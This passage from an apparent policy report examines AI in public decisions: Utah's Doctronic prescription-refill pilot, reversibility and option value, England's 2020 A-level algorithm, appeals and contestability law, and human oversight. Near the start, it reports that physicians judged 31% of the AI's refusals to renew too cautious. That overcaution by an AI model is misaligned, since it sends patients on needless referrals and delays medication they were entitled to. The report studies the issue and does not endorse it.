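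In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Renewing prescriptions is a different task, and agreement in the pilot was lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, based on a small sample and reviews by the company's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The second review could only raise the figure, because it took place only after a disagreement.

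The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. That works out to about 65 renewals that the first physician didn't approve and 87 needless referrals per 1,000 requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company can tune the system to approve more. Doing so would probably cut needless referrals, but it could also let through more wrong renewals, and the earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the new version.

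The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, notes that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a good sign, but it also means that agreement is an imprecise measure of accuracy. If two competent physicians disagree about 9% of cases, a system that never made a mistake could still appear to fail in 9% of them.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at worst, but outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

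### What a stage needs

Moving from one stage to the next should depend on a result that the company could fail to achieve. The Doctronic agreement lists what the company has to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. It fixes the number of patients in each phase, so a phase could end simply because the company has treated enough people. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase, but it gives no figure either.

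A stopping rule sets the acceptable number of errors before anyone has seen the results. For the acne app, the state could pause the pilot if physicians found three or more harmful prescriptions among the first 100. If physicians recognised every harmful prescription, this rule would have an 88% chance of stopping an app with a 5% rate of such errors, and an 8% chance of wrongly stopping one with a 1% rate. The rule also depends on how many cases physicians review. Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases, although the agreement calls for a review of all of them. With 1,000 patients, a 10% check covers only 100, and finding no errors would put the upper bound on the error rate at 3% instead of 0.3%.

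Each stage also needs to measure what happened to the patients. Doctronic's reviewers judged renewals from the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have noticed the gap. Doctronic has to report any harm it becomes aware of, but it may never hear from a patient who goes to another clinic with a bleed. Acne creams usually take weeks to work, so if 500 people signed up in the first month, the app would reach the weekly-sample stage before anyone knew how the first patients had done. Setting a minimum length for each stage and making a follow-up call to every patient would fix that at little cost.

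Finally, the state must be able to withdraw the system. On paper it can, since either the office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time for any reason. The permission also expires after 12 months unless the office grants an extension.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to use this power and suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it won't apply once the AI issues renewals by itself.

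Withdrawing the system also requires someone to take over its work. Doctronic says it has more than 100 physicians in Utah, who could probably handle renewals for 1,250 patients. If most of the state relied on the system and clinics had cut the staff who used to handle renewals, switching it off could leave people without their heart medication, and officials would hesitate to do so even with good reason. While the pilot is small, officials can test whether physicians are able to take over by switching the AI off for a day. The company should also record which version of the system issued each prescription, so that if a version proves faulty, physicians can find the patients still taking drugs it prescribed.

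## Reversible and irreversible decisions

If Utah ended its agreement with Doctronic, the AI would stop renewing prescriptions, but this would not help a patient who had already had a serious bleed. An office may be able to withdraw a system or reverse one of its decisions easily and still be unable to repair the harm.

### What it takes to undo an error

Reversibility is how fully, how cheaply and how soon people can undo the effects of a decision. To judge it, an office needs to ask whether anyone can undo the effect, what that would cost, how long it would take, and whether anyone will notice the error in time. In the benefits office, the answers vary a lot:

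| Error | Can anyone undo it? | Cost | Time | Who notices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter goes to the wrong department | Yes | Minutes of work | A day | Whoever opens it |
| Someone with no right to support receives it | Partly, if they can repay | Collection costs | Months | Perhaps nobody |
| An eligible family's payments stop | Yes, until they lose the flat | Back payments and fees | Weeks | The family |
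| The program deletes the only copy of a file | No | – | – | Whoever needs it next |

People complain about errors that hurt them but rarely report errors in their favour, so a wrong approval may last for years even if it is fairly easy to undo.

The cost and time needed to reverse a decision matter because very few effects are strictly impossible to undo. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) compares two mistakes by a manufacturer. One who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month and lose little, but one who builds too large a factory may be stuck with it for years. Forests cleared by loggers can take centuries to grow back, which for human purposes is as bad as never growing back.

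A restoration can also fall short of the original. Fisher and Krutilla compare a replanted wilderness to a copy of a painting, which satisfies most museum visitors but not the connoisseur. A family that loses its flat may find another of the same size, but the new one may be too far from the children's school.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have explained why an irreversible choice calls for extra care when there is more to learn. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed decisions such as whether to keep an ancient redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Officials can wait a year and still sell the timber, but they can't get the forest back once it is cleared. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, logging now has an extra disadvantage, because it removes the chance to use what they learn.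 The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year.

Suppose the managers of the benefits office are thinking of handing every claim to the program and letting the officers go. They believe there is a 70% chance that the program will work well on the town's claims, in which case the office gains 100 (in thousands of euros). Otherwise it loses 150, because wrong decisions pile up while it hires and trains new staff. Acting now is worth

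0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25

The managers could first run a trial in which officers check every decision. The trial will show whether the program works, but it postpones the savings, so the gain falls to 90. If the trial goes badly, the officers stay and the office loses nothing. Waiting is worth

0.7 × 90 = 63

Now suppose the officers would go on leave with a right to return, so the office could go back to the old arrangement for a total loss of 20. Acting now would then be worth

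0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64

which is slightly better than waiting. The answer flips when the total loss is about 23.

In general, let p be the probability that acting is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and d the cost of the delay. Waiting is better when

(1 − p) × L > p × d

The gain from acting no longer affects the decision. A program that would save the office ten times as much should still go through the trial, provided the trial still costs only 10. People who argue that a system is too beneficial to delay therefore need to show that the delay itself would cause a large loss.

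The calculation also shows why it matters whether anyone notices an error in time. If the managers have a 90% chance of noticing that the program has failed while the officers can still return, the expected loss from a failure is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 150 = 33. That is above 23, so they should wait after all. They should act now only if their chance of noticing in time is more than 97%.

Economists use "option value" for two slightly different quantities, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. If the managers waited, learned nothing and went ahead anyway, the expected value would be 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 150 = 18. Learning raises it to 63, and the difference of 45 is the quasi-option value, which Arrow, Fisher and Henry introduced. Investors use "option value" to mean the net advantage of waiting over acting now, 63 − 25 = 38. This is 7 lower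 than the quasi-option value because it also counts the expected loss from the delay.

### From option value to a stricter threshold

The formula that weighs the losses from the two errors still determines how sure the managers should be before they act. Wrongly holding back loses them the whole gain of 100 if they must make a final decision today, but only 10 if they can run a trial.

| Loss if acting is wrong | Act now if there can be no trial | Act now if a trial would settle the matter |
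|---|---|---|
| 20 (reversible) | above 17% | above 67% |
| 150 (irreversible) | above 60% | above 94% |

An irreversible loss raises the threshold in both columns, and the chance to learn raises it further. Canadian government rules include a score for how reversible the effects of an automated decision are. The EU's AI Act includes reversibility among its criteria for adding uses to its high-risk list, and many developers make AI agents ask permission before doing anything irreversible.

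The argument for stricter thresholds needs four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows whether acting is right.
2. Waiting will produce useful evidence.
3. People can reverse a decision to hold back more easily than a decision to act.
4. The delay costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent.

Anthony Fisher later argued that uncertainty, the prospect of reducing it, and irreversibility are enough to give the reversible alternative some extra value. The fourth premise determines whether that value is large enough to change the decision.

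The second premise is easy to overlook. The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. With no information to gain, waiting is worth 18 in the example and acting now is worth 25. A regulator who keeps a system out of use for a year without arranging a trial or collecting data deprives everyone of its benefits for that year and learns little. The evidence doesn't need to be certain, though. Because the possible loss is so large, even waiting for a trial with a one-in-six chance of settling the matter would be slightly better than acting now.

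### Whether every act is irreversible

Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how one describes it. The office can resume a payment it stopped in March, but it can't go back and deliver the money in March. A sceptic might say that the distinction is empty because nobody can undo anything. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, takes this objection seriously. Time runs in one direction, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back.

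Fisher and Krutilla reply that people can repair the consequences of some decisions but not others, even though they can't return to the moment of choice. That reply works, but it makes reversibility a matter of degree. A rule that sorts decisions into "reversible" and "irreversible" therefore needs a cut-off, such as whether the office can restore the claimant's position within 30 days for less than €500.

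Irreversibility also matters little when the loss is small. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which doesn't grow back but which few people miss. Similarly, the office can't unsend a letter with a spelling mistake, but that is no reason to have an officer approve every letter. Sunstein compares this to the law on preliminary injunctions, where a court steps in only if the harm is serious as well as irreparable.

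If permanence matters only because it makes a harm worse, the error cost should already include it. The loss of 150 in the example is high because the officers have gone. An assessor who sets a high error cost because an effect is permanent, then adds a penalty for irreversibility, may be counting the same thing twice. The reason for an extra margin is the lost chance to learn, which the error cost doesn't include.

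Sunstein's second reason to treat some losses separately is that an extinct species or a ruined landscape may be different in kind from anything money can buy, without being infinitely valuable. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends the discussion to medicine and public health. This difference in kind doesn't determine how strict a threshold should be, but it does count against a deployer who classes a decision as reversible because the victims will receive compensation.

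### When holding back does permanent harm

In the redwood example, only one of the two choices is final. Fisher and Krutilla give another example, the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. A government that protects them can still build a geothermal power station later, but a power station would eventually stop the geysers for good.

In most decisions about people, an error in either direction can do lasting harm, as with Doctronic's blood thinners. A family can lose its flat while its claim sits in a queue, just as it can if the office refuses the claim. A rule of "when in doubt, don't act" doesn't help in these cases because not acting is also dangerous.

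Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for so long that waiting for better evidence has nearly permanent effects. The US judge Richard Posner therefore defends modest emissions cuts now as a way to buy the option of slowing warming more cheaply later. But money spent on new equipment can't be recovered either, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on other risks of lasting harm. Sunstein concludes that regulators often face irreversible losses whichever option they choose.

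The calculation should include the harm of delay. In the office example, waiting is no longer worthwhile if the delay loses more than 64 of the 100 the office hoped to gain. The loss may well be larger than that in an office with a long queue, which should then consider a less drastic way to gain time. For example, it could let the program approve claims provisionally and have officers check them within a month. A wrong approval would cost some money, but provisional approval keeps the family housed while the office learns more.

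### When more information is on the way

When a choice is all-or-nothing, the more people expect to learn, the more cautious they should be today. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) shows that the prospect of better information never makes an irreversible step more attractive than a choice that leaves it open. This also holds in Epstein's model of a planner who can turn farmland into highways a little at a time but can't turn highways back into farmland. The more the planner expects to learn before the next round of building, the less land it makes sense to pave now.

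With savings, however, expecting to learn more about investment returns can lead people to keep either more or less in reserve. Money spent today is gone, so they have a reason to spend less until they know more. But the information will also help them invest better, so they can worry less about the future and spend more now. In Epstein's model, which effect is stronger depends on people's attitude to risk. People who would accept a bet with an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth save more when they expect to learn, while the more risk-averse people who would refuse it save less.

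Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find a similar split for a product that may be toxic, where the harm depends on people's total use over the years. Expected research gives people a reason to delay precautions until they know whether they need them. But their later exposure will also vary with the findings, which is a reason to take precautions early. For the family of preferences behind the bet above, expected research justifies using less of the product now only if people would take the bet.

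How much this weakens the original argument is disputed. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that economists had mistaken sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that expected learning favours flexibility in more cases than Epstein's results suggest. They call the two genuine exceptions they discuss "somewhat special" and probably unimportant in practice.

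The all-or-nothing result applies to a decision to evict someone or delete a record, and it supports waiting. Epstein's doubts apply more to how much to spend on safeguards. An office that expects a thorough audit of its program in the spring could reasonably put off hiring ten permanent reviewers until then, as long as it can remedy any harm done in the meantime.

### A benefit repaid after an eviction

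Suppose the program wrongly stops a family's housing support in March. The family appeals and wins, and in July the office repays everything with interest. The office records the decision as fully reversed. But the landlord evicted the family in June, and somebody else now lives in the flat.

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes losses that are irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, or because the available remedy is not enough. The family's loss is of the second kind. The back payment covers the missing rent, but the family still has to pay for a move and may have spent weeks in a hostel.

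The deadline that matters is therefore the eviction date, whatever the official time limit for appeals. Say that a wrongful stop costs the family €500 if the office corrects it before the eviction and €10,000 if it doesn't, and that failing to stop a payment to someone who doesn't qualify still costs the office €500. The faster the office corrects its errors, the less certain the program has to be before it stops a payment:

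| Errors corrected before eviction | Average cost of a wrongful stop | Certainty needed to stop a payment |
|---|---|---|
| All | €500 | above 50% |
| 9 in 10 | €1,450 | above 74% |
| Half | €5,250 | above 91% |

The same software can therefore be good enough for a town that settles appeals in an afternoon but not for one that takes nine months. The slow town could improve its software, but it might do better to keep paying the rent until an officer has looked at the case. If the suspicion turns out to be right, the office may be able to recover the money from later payments, which is usually much easier than undoing an eviction.

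### England's 2020 A-level grades

In 2020, the pandemic stopped pupils in England from sitting their A-levels, the school-leaving exams that universities base most offers on. Teachers estimated each pupil's grades instead, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise them. When the results came out on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. That was more than a quarter of a million grades.

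The government had promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results. An MP recalled at a UK Parliament hearing that Ofqual published the criteria for these appeals on 15 August and then retracted them. On 17 August, ministers dropped the algorithm. Pupils got the grades their teachers had given them, and according to The Independent, those to whom the algorithm had given a higher grade could keep it.

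The correction of grades was about as good as one could hope for, since it took four days and covered everyone who had lost out. People noticed the problem quickly because results came out across the country on one morning, and hundreds of thousands of pupils could compare them with what their teachers had expected. If an algorithm had made the same number of errors over ten years, most of the pupils would probably have had to challenge their grades alone.

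University places were harder to restore. Universities had begun filling them based on the first results, and courses have limited space. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but Times Higher Education's *U-turn on A-level grades leaves university admissions in disarray* (2020) reports that universities still might not have room for every eligible applicant. A medical school with 200 places, for example, might have given 20 of them to other applicants before the change. If 20 rejected students then turned out to have the grades, the school could take more than 200 students, turn the 20 away or hold places for them next year. Holding places would leave only 180 for next year's applicants, who had nothing to do with the mistake.

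Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged in a statement to the UK Parliament that the episode would affect the following year's candidates because they would be competing for the same opportunities. He later argued that universities should have offered more places the next year to make up for wrongful exclusions. According to The National, he also called it "hopelessly naive" to allocate university places based on an estimate.

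Returning to the teachers' grades also replaced the algorithm's errors with whatever errors those grades contained, though these caused less public anger. The National cites research from University College London and the London School of Economics that found that pupils whose parents had degrees were 15% more likely to do better under teacher assessment than under the algorithm, even after the researchers allowed for social background and earlier results.

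A threshold based on reversibility would have focused on the point at which universities used grades to allocate places. Ofqual could have released provisional grades some weeks before universities had to act on them, with an appeals procedure already in place. Pupils and universities would have had a more anxious summer and perhaps a later start to term, but the four days of protest would have happened while every place was still open.

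### Small steps that add up

A series of decisions can be irreversible even if each one is easy to undo. Suppose the benefits program sometimes pays honest tenants' rent a week late. Each delay does little damage because the office always sends the money eventually. But after a few hundred delays, landlords in the town conclude that tenants on housing support pay late, and they stop renting to them. Even if the office pays interest on all the late rent, the landlords may not change their minds.

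The same can happen to the office's own staff. Suppose it starts with 20 officers and lets one go each time the program takes on more claims. An experienced officer can train two newcomers a year. If the office decides to go back when it has 10 officers left, it can be at full strength within a year. With one officer left, it needs three years, as the trained staff grows from 1 to 3, then 9, then 27. With none left, nobody can teach the work. Fisher and Krutilla compare dying crafts to species, which are hardly affected by the death of one animal until only the last breeding pair is left.

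Somebody who assesses each departure on its own would approve all 20, since each looks much like the one before. The office therefore needs to set a limit on the total while it still has plenty of officers. If it keeps at least seven officers, it can always get back to 20 within a year.

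## The ability to contest a decision

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. An office usually reopens a case only when somebody complains, so it can leave most of its wrongful refusals in place even if it has enough trained officers to undo any refusal.

### What a family needs in order to challenge a decision

Suppose the benefits program wrongly stops a family's housing support. The family needs notice, or they may find out only when the landlord asks for the rent. They also need reasons specific enough to dispute. "Your income is too high" gives them little to dispute, but "we counted €900 a month from a bakery" lets them reply that the job ended in January.

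Someone with the power to change the result then has to review the case. A call-centre worker who can only read out what is on the screen doesn't count, and neither does an officer who always follows the program's answer. The remedy also has to arrive in time to prevent the eviction.

An explanation gives the family only the reasons for a decision. They might receive a clear explanation of how the program weighed their income and still have nobody to send a payslip to. Without an explanation, they could still challenge the decision by asking an officer to decide the whole claim again, but they would have to guess which documents to send.

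Contestability also differs from reversibility. The office may be able to restore a payment in five minutes, but it won't if the family never learns of the mistake or is afraid to complain. But people can contest a decision with irreversible effects if they get the chance before it takes effect, as when a court hears a tenant before an eviction.

### How many errors an appeal route corrects

A wrongful denial stays in place if the process fails at any step, so the share of errors corrected is a product:

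share corrected = share notified × share of those who appeal × share of appeals that succeed

Suppose an office wrongly denies 1,000 claims. It notifies 90% of the claimants, 12% of those appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed:

1,000 × 0.9 × 0.12 × 0.8 ≈ 86

The other 914 errors remain uncorrected. About 100 people never hear of the decision, 792 hear of it but don't appeal, and 22 appeal and lose. If a quarter of the successful appeals are decided after the eviction, only 65 families get a remedy in time.

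Perfect notice would raise the number of corrections from 86 to 96, and perfect reviewers would raise it to 108. Doubling the share of people who appeal would raise it to 173. An office with these figures should therefore make its letters clearer and help people with the forms before it tries to improve its reviewers.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Some treatments need prior authorisation, which means the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of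 the appealed denials.

Multiplying the last two figures shows that insurers reversed about 9.3% of all denials, or some 380,000. Insurers use AI to review only some requests, and the figures don't separate those from the rest.

The 9.3% also isn't the share of errors corrected, because many denials were presumably right. Even a reversal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, since the original request may have been missing a document.

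The bigger problem is that people who appeal are not a random sample. Patients with a strong case or a persistent doctor are probably more likely to appeal, so nobody can assume that 80.7% of the other denials were wrong too. The table shows how much depends on the unknown figure. It assumes that every reversed denial was wrong and that every denial the insurer upheld was right:

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrongful denials in total | Share of them corrected |
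|---|---|---|
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 11.5% |
| 20% | 1.1 million | 34% |
| 5% | 0.6 million | 68% |

The same appeal figures could therefore come from a poor system for correcting errors or a fairly good one. Someone would have to examine a sample of the unappealed denials to find out which.

Appeal success rates also vary a lot between insurers. At Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, patients appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51.0% of those appeals. At Centene, they won 95.5%. A rate that high suggests that the first decisions were careless or that the insurer often asked for documents too late, but it also means the appeals were worth making.

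KFF mentions a bill in Congress that would penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often. This would give insurers a reason to decide claims more carefully the first time. But because insurers decide these appeals themselves, they could also lower their reversal rates by rejecting valid ones.

### A hearing before or after the loss

US courts have long had to decide what opportunity people must have to object before the government takes something from them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court considered New York rules that let officials stop welfare payments before holding a full hearing. The Court required a hearing before payments stopped. Recipients had to get notice with reasons and a chance to speak and question witnesses, and an impartial official had to decide. The Court's main concern was that an eligible person could be left with nothing to live on while waiting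 for a hearing.

In dissent, Justice Hugo Black warned that if officials couldn't easily stop payments, they would take longer to approve new claims. Such delays would hurt people who aren't yet receiving anything.

Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* went the other way on disability benefits. The Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce it
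3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The factors resemble the rule for adding safeguards. Suppose a hearing would cut the chance of a wrongful stop from 5% to 2%, and a wrongful stop costs a family €10,000. The hearing would then prevent an average loss of €300 per case, so an office should hold it only if it costs less than that. The Court did not make this kind of calculation, and judges can disagree widely about each factor.

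The Court decided that a hearing after the cut-off was enough because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, medical reports seemed more reliable than disputed testimony, and anyone who won would receive full back pay. However, the wait for a final decision could exceed a year. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that George Eldridge's family had lost its home and furniture after the payments stopped, which back pay would not undo.

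The parties also disagreed about how often officials made mistakes, putting the reversal rate anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions they counted. The Court was right to be wary of these figures, for the same reason that the Medicare Advantage figures don't show how accurate the denials are.

### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

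The German agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to pay their debts, and lenders use the resulting score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treated the score itself as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, in the words of the law firm Arthur Cox. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender. This matters to people contesting a decision because a bank clerk may be able to reconsider a loan but not to explain or correct the agency's score.

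In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract, worth €10 a month according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, states that an explanation of such a decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests, as MLex reports in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

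The EU has not yet amended Article 22 but may do so soon. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April, a compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) restored the prohibition but clarified that, under the exception for contracts, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it instead.

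The EU member states agreed on their position in October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, notes that negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have one in February.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to have the deployer explain what role the system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it also applies when a person makes the final decision using the system's output. But Article 86 does not provide a review or a remedy, so a family would have to find those in other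 law, such as the national rules on benefit appeals.

The UK relies more heavily on appeals. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces the general prohibition on automating significant decisions with permission to automate most of them. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The new provisions do not set an accuracy requirement or a deadline for answering a challenge, although ministers can add rules on when an organisation must act.

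The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets police and other law enforcement bodies set aside these safeguards for reasons such as national security, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect who must not learn of an investigation can't appeal, so this required review takes the place of a challenge.

### Whether good appeals can justify more errors

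The UK approach raises a more general question: if people can get errors corrected, may an office use a less reliable program?

There is a good case for relying on appeals. They direct officers' time to disputed decisions and bring in facts the program didn't have. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewing them all at €50 each would cost €50,000. If those 100 people appealed, along with 50 whose claims the office had rightly refused, the reviews would cost €7,500 and correct the same errors. Insisting on a more accurate program might also delay payments to everyone else for months.

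How much less reliable the program may be depends on the share of errors that appeals correct in time. In the eviction example, a wrongful stop costs the family €500 if the office corrects it before the eviction and €10,000 if it doesn't. Say the office would accept one wrongful stop per 1,000 claims if nobody could appeal, which is an expected loss of €10 per claim. The table shows the error rates that would produce the same loss:

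| Share corrected before eviction | Average cost of a wrongful stop | Wrongful stops allowed per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 | 1.0 |
| 8.6% | €9,179 | 1.1 |
| 50% | €5,250 | 1.9 |
| 80% | €2,400 | 4.2 |

With the earlier figures of 90%, 12% and 80%, appeals correct only 8.6% of errors, so they justify almost no relaxation of the threshold. An office that looked only at the 80% success rate might conclude that it could accept about four times as many errors. Its expected loss would then be about €38 per claim instead of €10.

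The table leaves out the cost of hearing appeals and holds the share of errors corrected constant as the error rate rises. In practice, that share may fall. Suppose officers can decide 100 appeals a month and receive 80. If a less accurate program doubles the number received to 160, the queue grows by 60 a month. After six months, a new appeal waits more than three and a half months, and the landlord may evict the family before it is heard. The higher error rate, accepted because families could appeal, would then have made appeals less effective.

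### People who don't appeal

A high average correction rate can also hide a group whose wrongful stops are corrected much less often. Suppose appeals correct 80% of wrongful stops overall, but 98% for half the claimants and 62% for the other half, which includes more people who are ill, can't read the letter or don't trust the office. If the office makes the program cheaper by letting the error rate rise from 1 to 4.2 per 1,000, the average loss stays the same. But uncorrected stops fall from 1 per 1,000 to less than 0.1 in the first group and rise to 1.6 in the second.

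The office can make appeals easier, for example by accepting a phone call as an appeal and paying for independent advisers. Fuller notice may also help, and Canadian federal rules require it for systems with a higher impact level. If a gap between groups remains, the office should base its required reliability on the group with the lowest share of corrections.

When an error is very expensive, it makes more sense to check for it before the harm occurs than to wait for an appeal. If a €50 review by an officer reliably catches a wrongful stop of payments before it costs a family €10,000, reviewing every stop is worthwhile when more than 0.5% of them are wrong. Continuing payments until a hearing, as *Goldberg* requires for welfare, also prevents the worst harm, but only for people who respond to the notice.

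Some errors never produce an appeal, however good the procedure is. Claimants rarely report wrong approvals, and a jobseeker may not know that software ranked them too low for anyone to read their application. A child is unlikely to appeal when a program that screens reports of neglect dismisses a real case. An office that measures accuracy by counting complaints could think its program had improved when complaints fell only because the office had stopped sending clear letters.

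An automatic review of a random sample can detect many of these errors. Suppose 3,000 of the payments the office stopped were never appealed, and officers re-examine 300 of them at a cost of €15,000. If they find 15 wrongful stops, the error rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. The Medicare Advantage data lack this error rate for decisions that nobody appealed.

Reviewing the sample corrects only 15 of the roughly 150 errors. To correct the rest, the office has to look for a common cause, such as an employer's faulty payroll file, and reopen every case it affected. Successful appeals should lead to the same search. In Australia, officials kept raising unlawful welfare debts after tribunals overturned individual ones.

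The sample has to include cases where the program took no action, such as dismissed reports and unread job applications. Officers may also need to contact the people concerned, because officers, like Doctronic's reviewers, may not notice what is missing from a file.

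## Human oversight as a condition of deployment

An appeal can only correct an error that somebody has noticed, so rules for high-stakes AI often also require people to look for errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. How much oversight helps depends on what the overseers do with a system's output, which researchers can measure.

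### Approval, monitoring and audit

An officer in the benefits office could approve each of the program's decisions before it takes effect. An officer could instead monitor the program while it works and step in when something looks wrong. Or the program could work alone while officers audit a sample of its decisions afterwards. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the common terms "human in the loop" for people who take part in the decisions and "human on the loop" for people who supervise a system that runs by itself.

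| | Approving each case | Monitoring | Auditing a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to read the file before the decision takes effect | Enough warning to step in before any harm | Hours per batch, but no deadline for a single case |
| Information | The claimant's documents as well as the program's output | Live warning signs and the program's known weaknesses | Full logs and what happened to the claimants |
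| Skill | Deciding a claim without the program | Recognising odd behaviour and taking over | Drawing a fair sample and finding common causes |
| Authority | Rejecting the output without risk to one's career | Stopping the whole program | Reopening old cases and ordering repairs |

An officer who needs ten minutes to check a claim can get through 42 in a seven-hour day. If the manager sets a quota of 200 a day, the officer has about two minutes for each claim and will probably spend them reading the program's summary.

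The summary may not reveal a mistake. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that an invented reference in a research paper looks just like a real one, so a reviewer has to search for the cited work. Similarly, an officer has to look at the payslip to tell that the program misread it. A second officer who reads only the same summary can't catch the mistake either.

Monitoring takes less work than approval, but people are bad at it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people struggle to stay alert during long periods of passive watching. They also get less practice at the task they may suddenly have to take over. Checks also need to be frequent enough, because errors accumulate over long tasks. A program that gets each step right 95% of the time has only about an even chance of completing 13 steps without a mistake.

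An audit can find patterns that nobody would see in a single case, but by then the harm may already have happened. Audits therefore suit a program that charges late fees, which can be refunded, better than one that can cause evictions.

Officers also need to be free to disagree with the program. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on overrides. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

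### When review makes decisions worse

Reviewers can correct a system's mistakes, but they can also overturn its correct decisions. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The errors that remain are those the reviewer misses plus those the reviewer adds:

combined error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

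Suppose an officer catches half of the program's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct decisions:

| Program's error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 12.4% |

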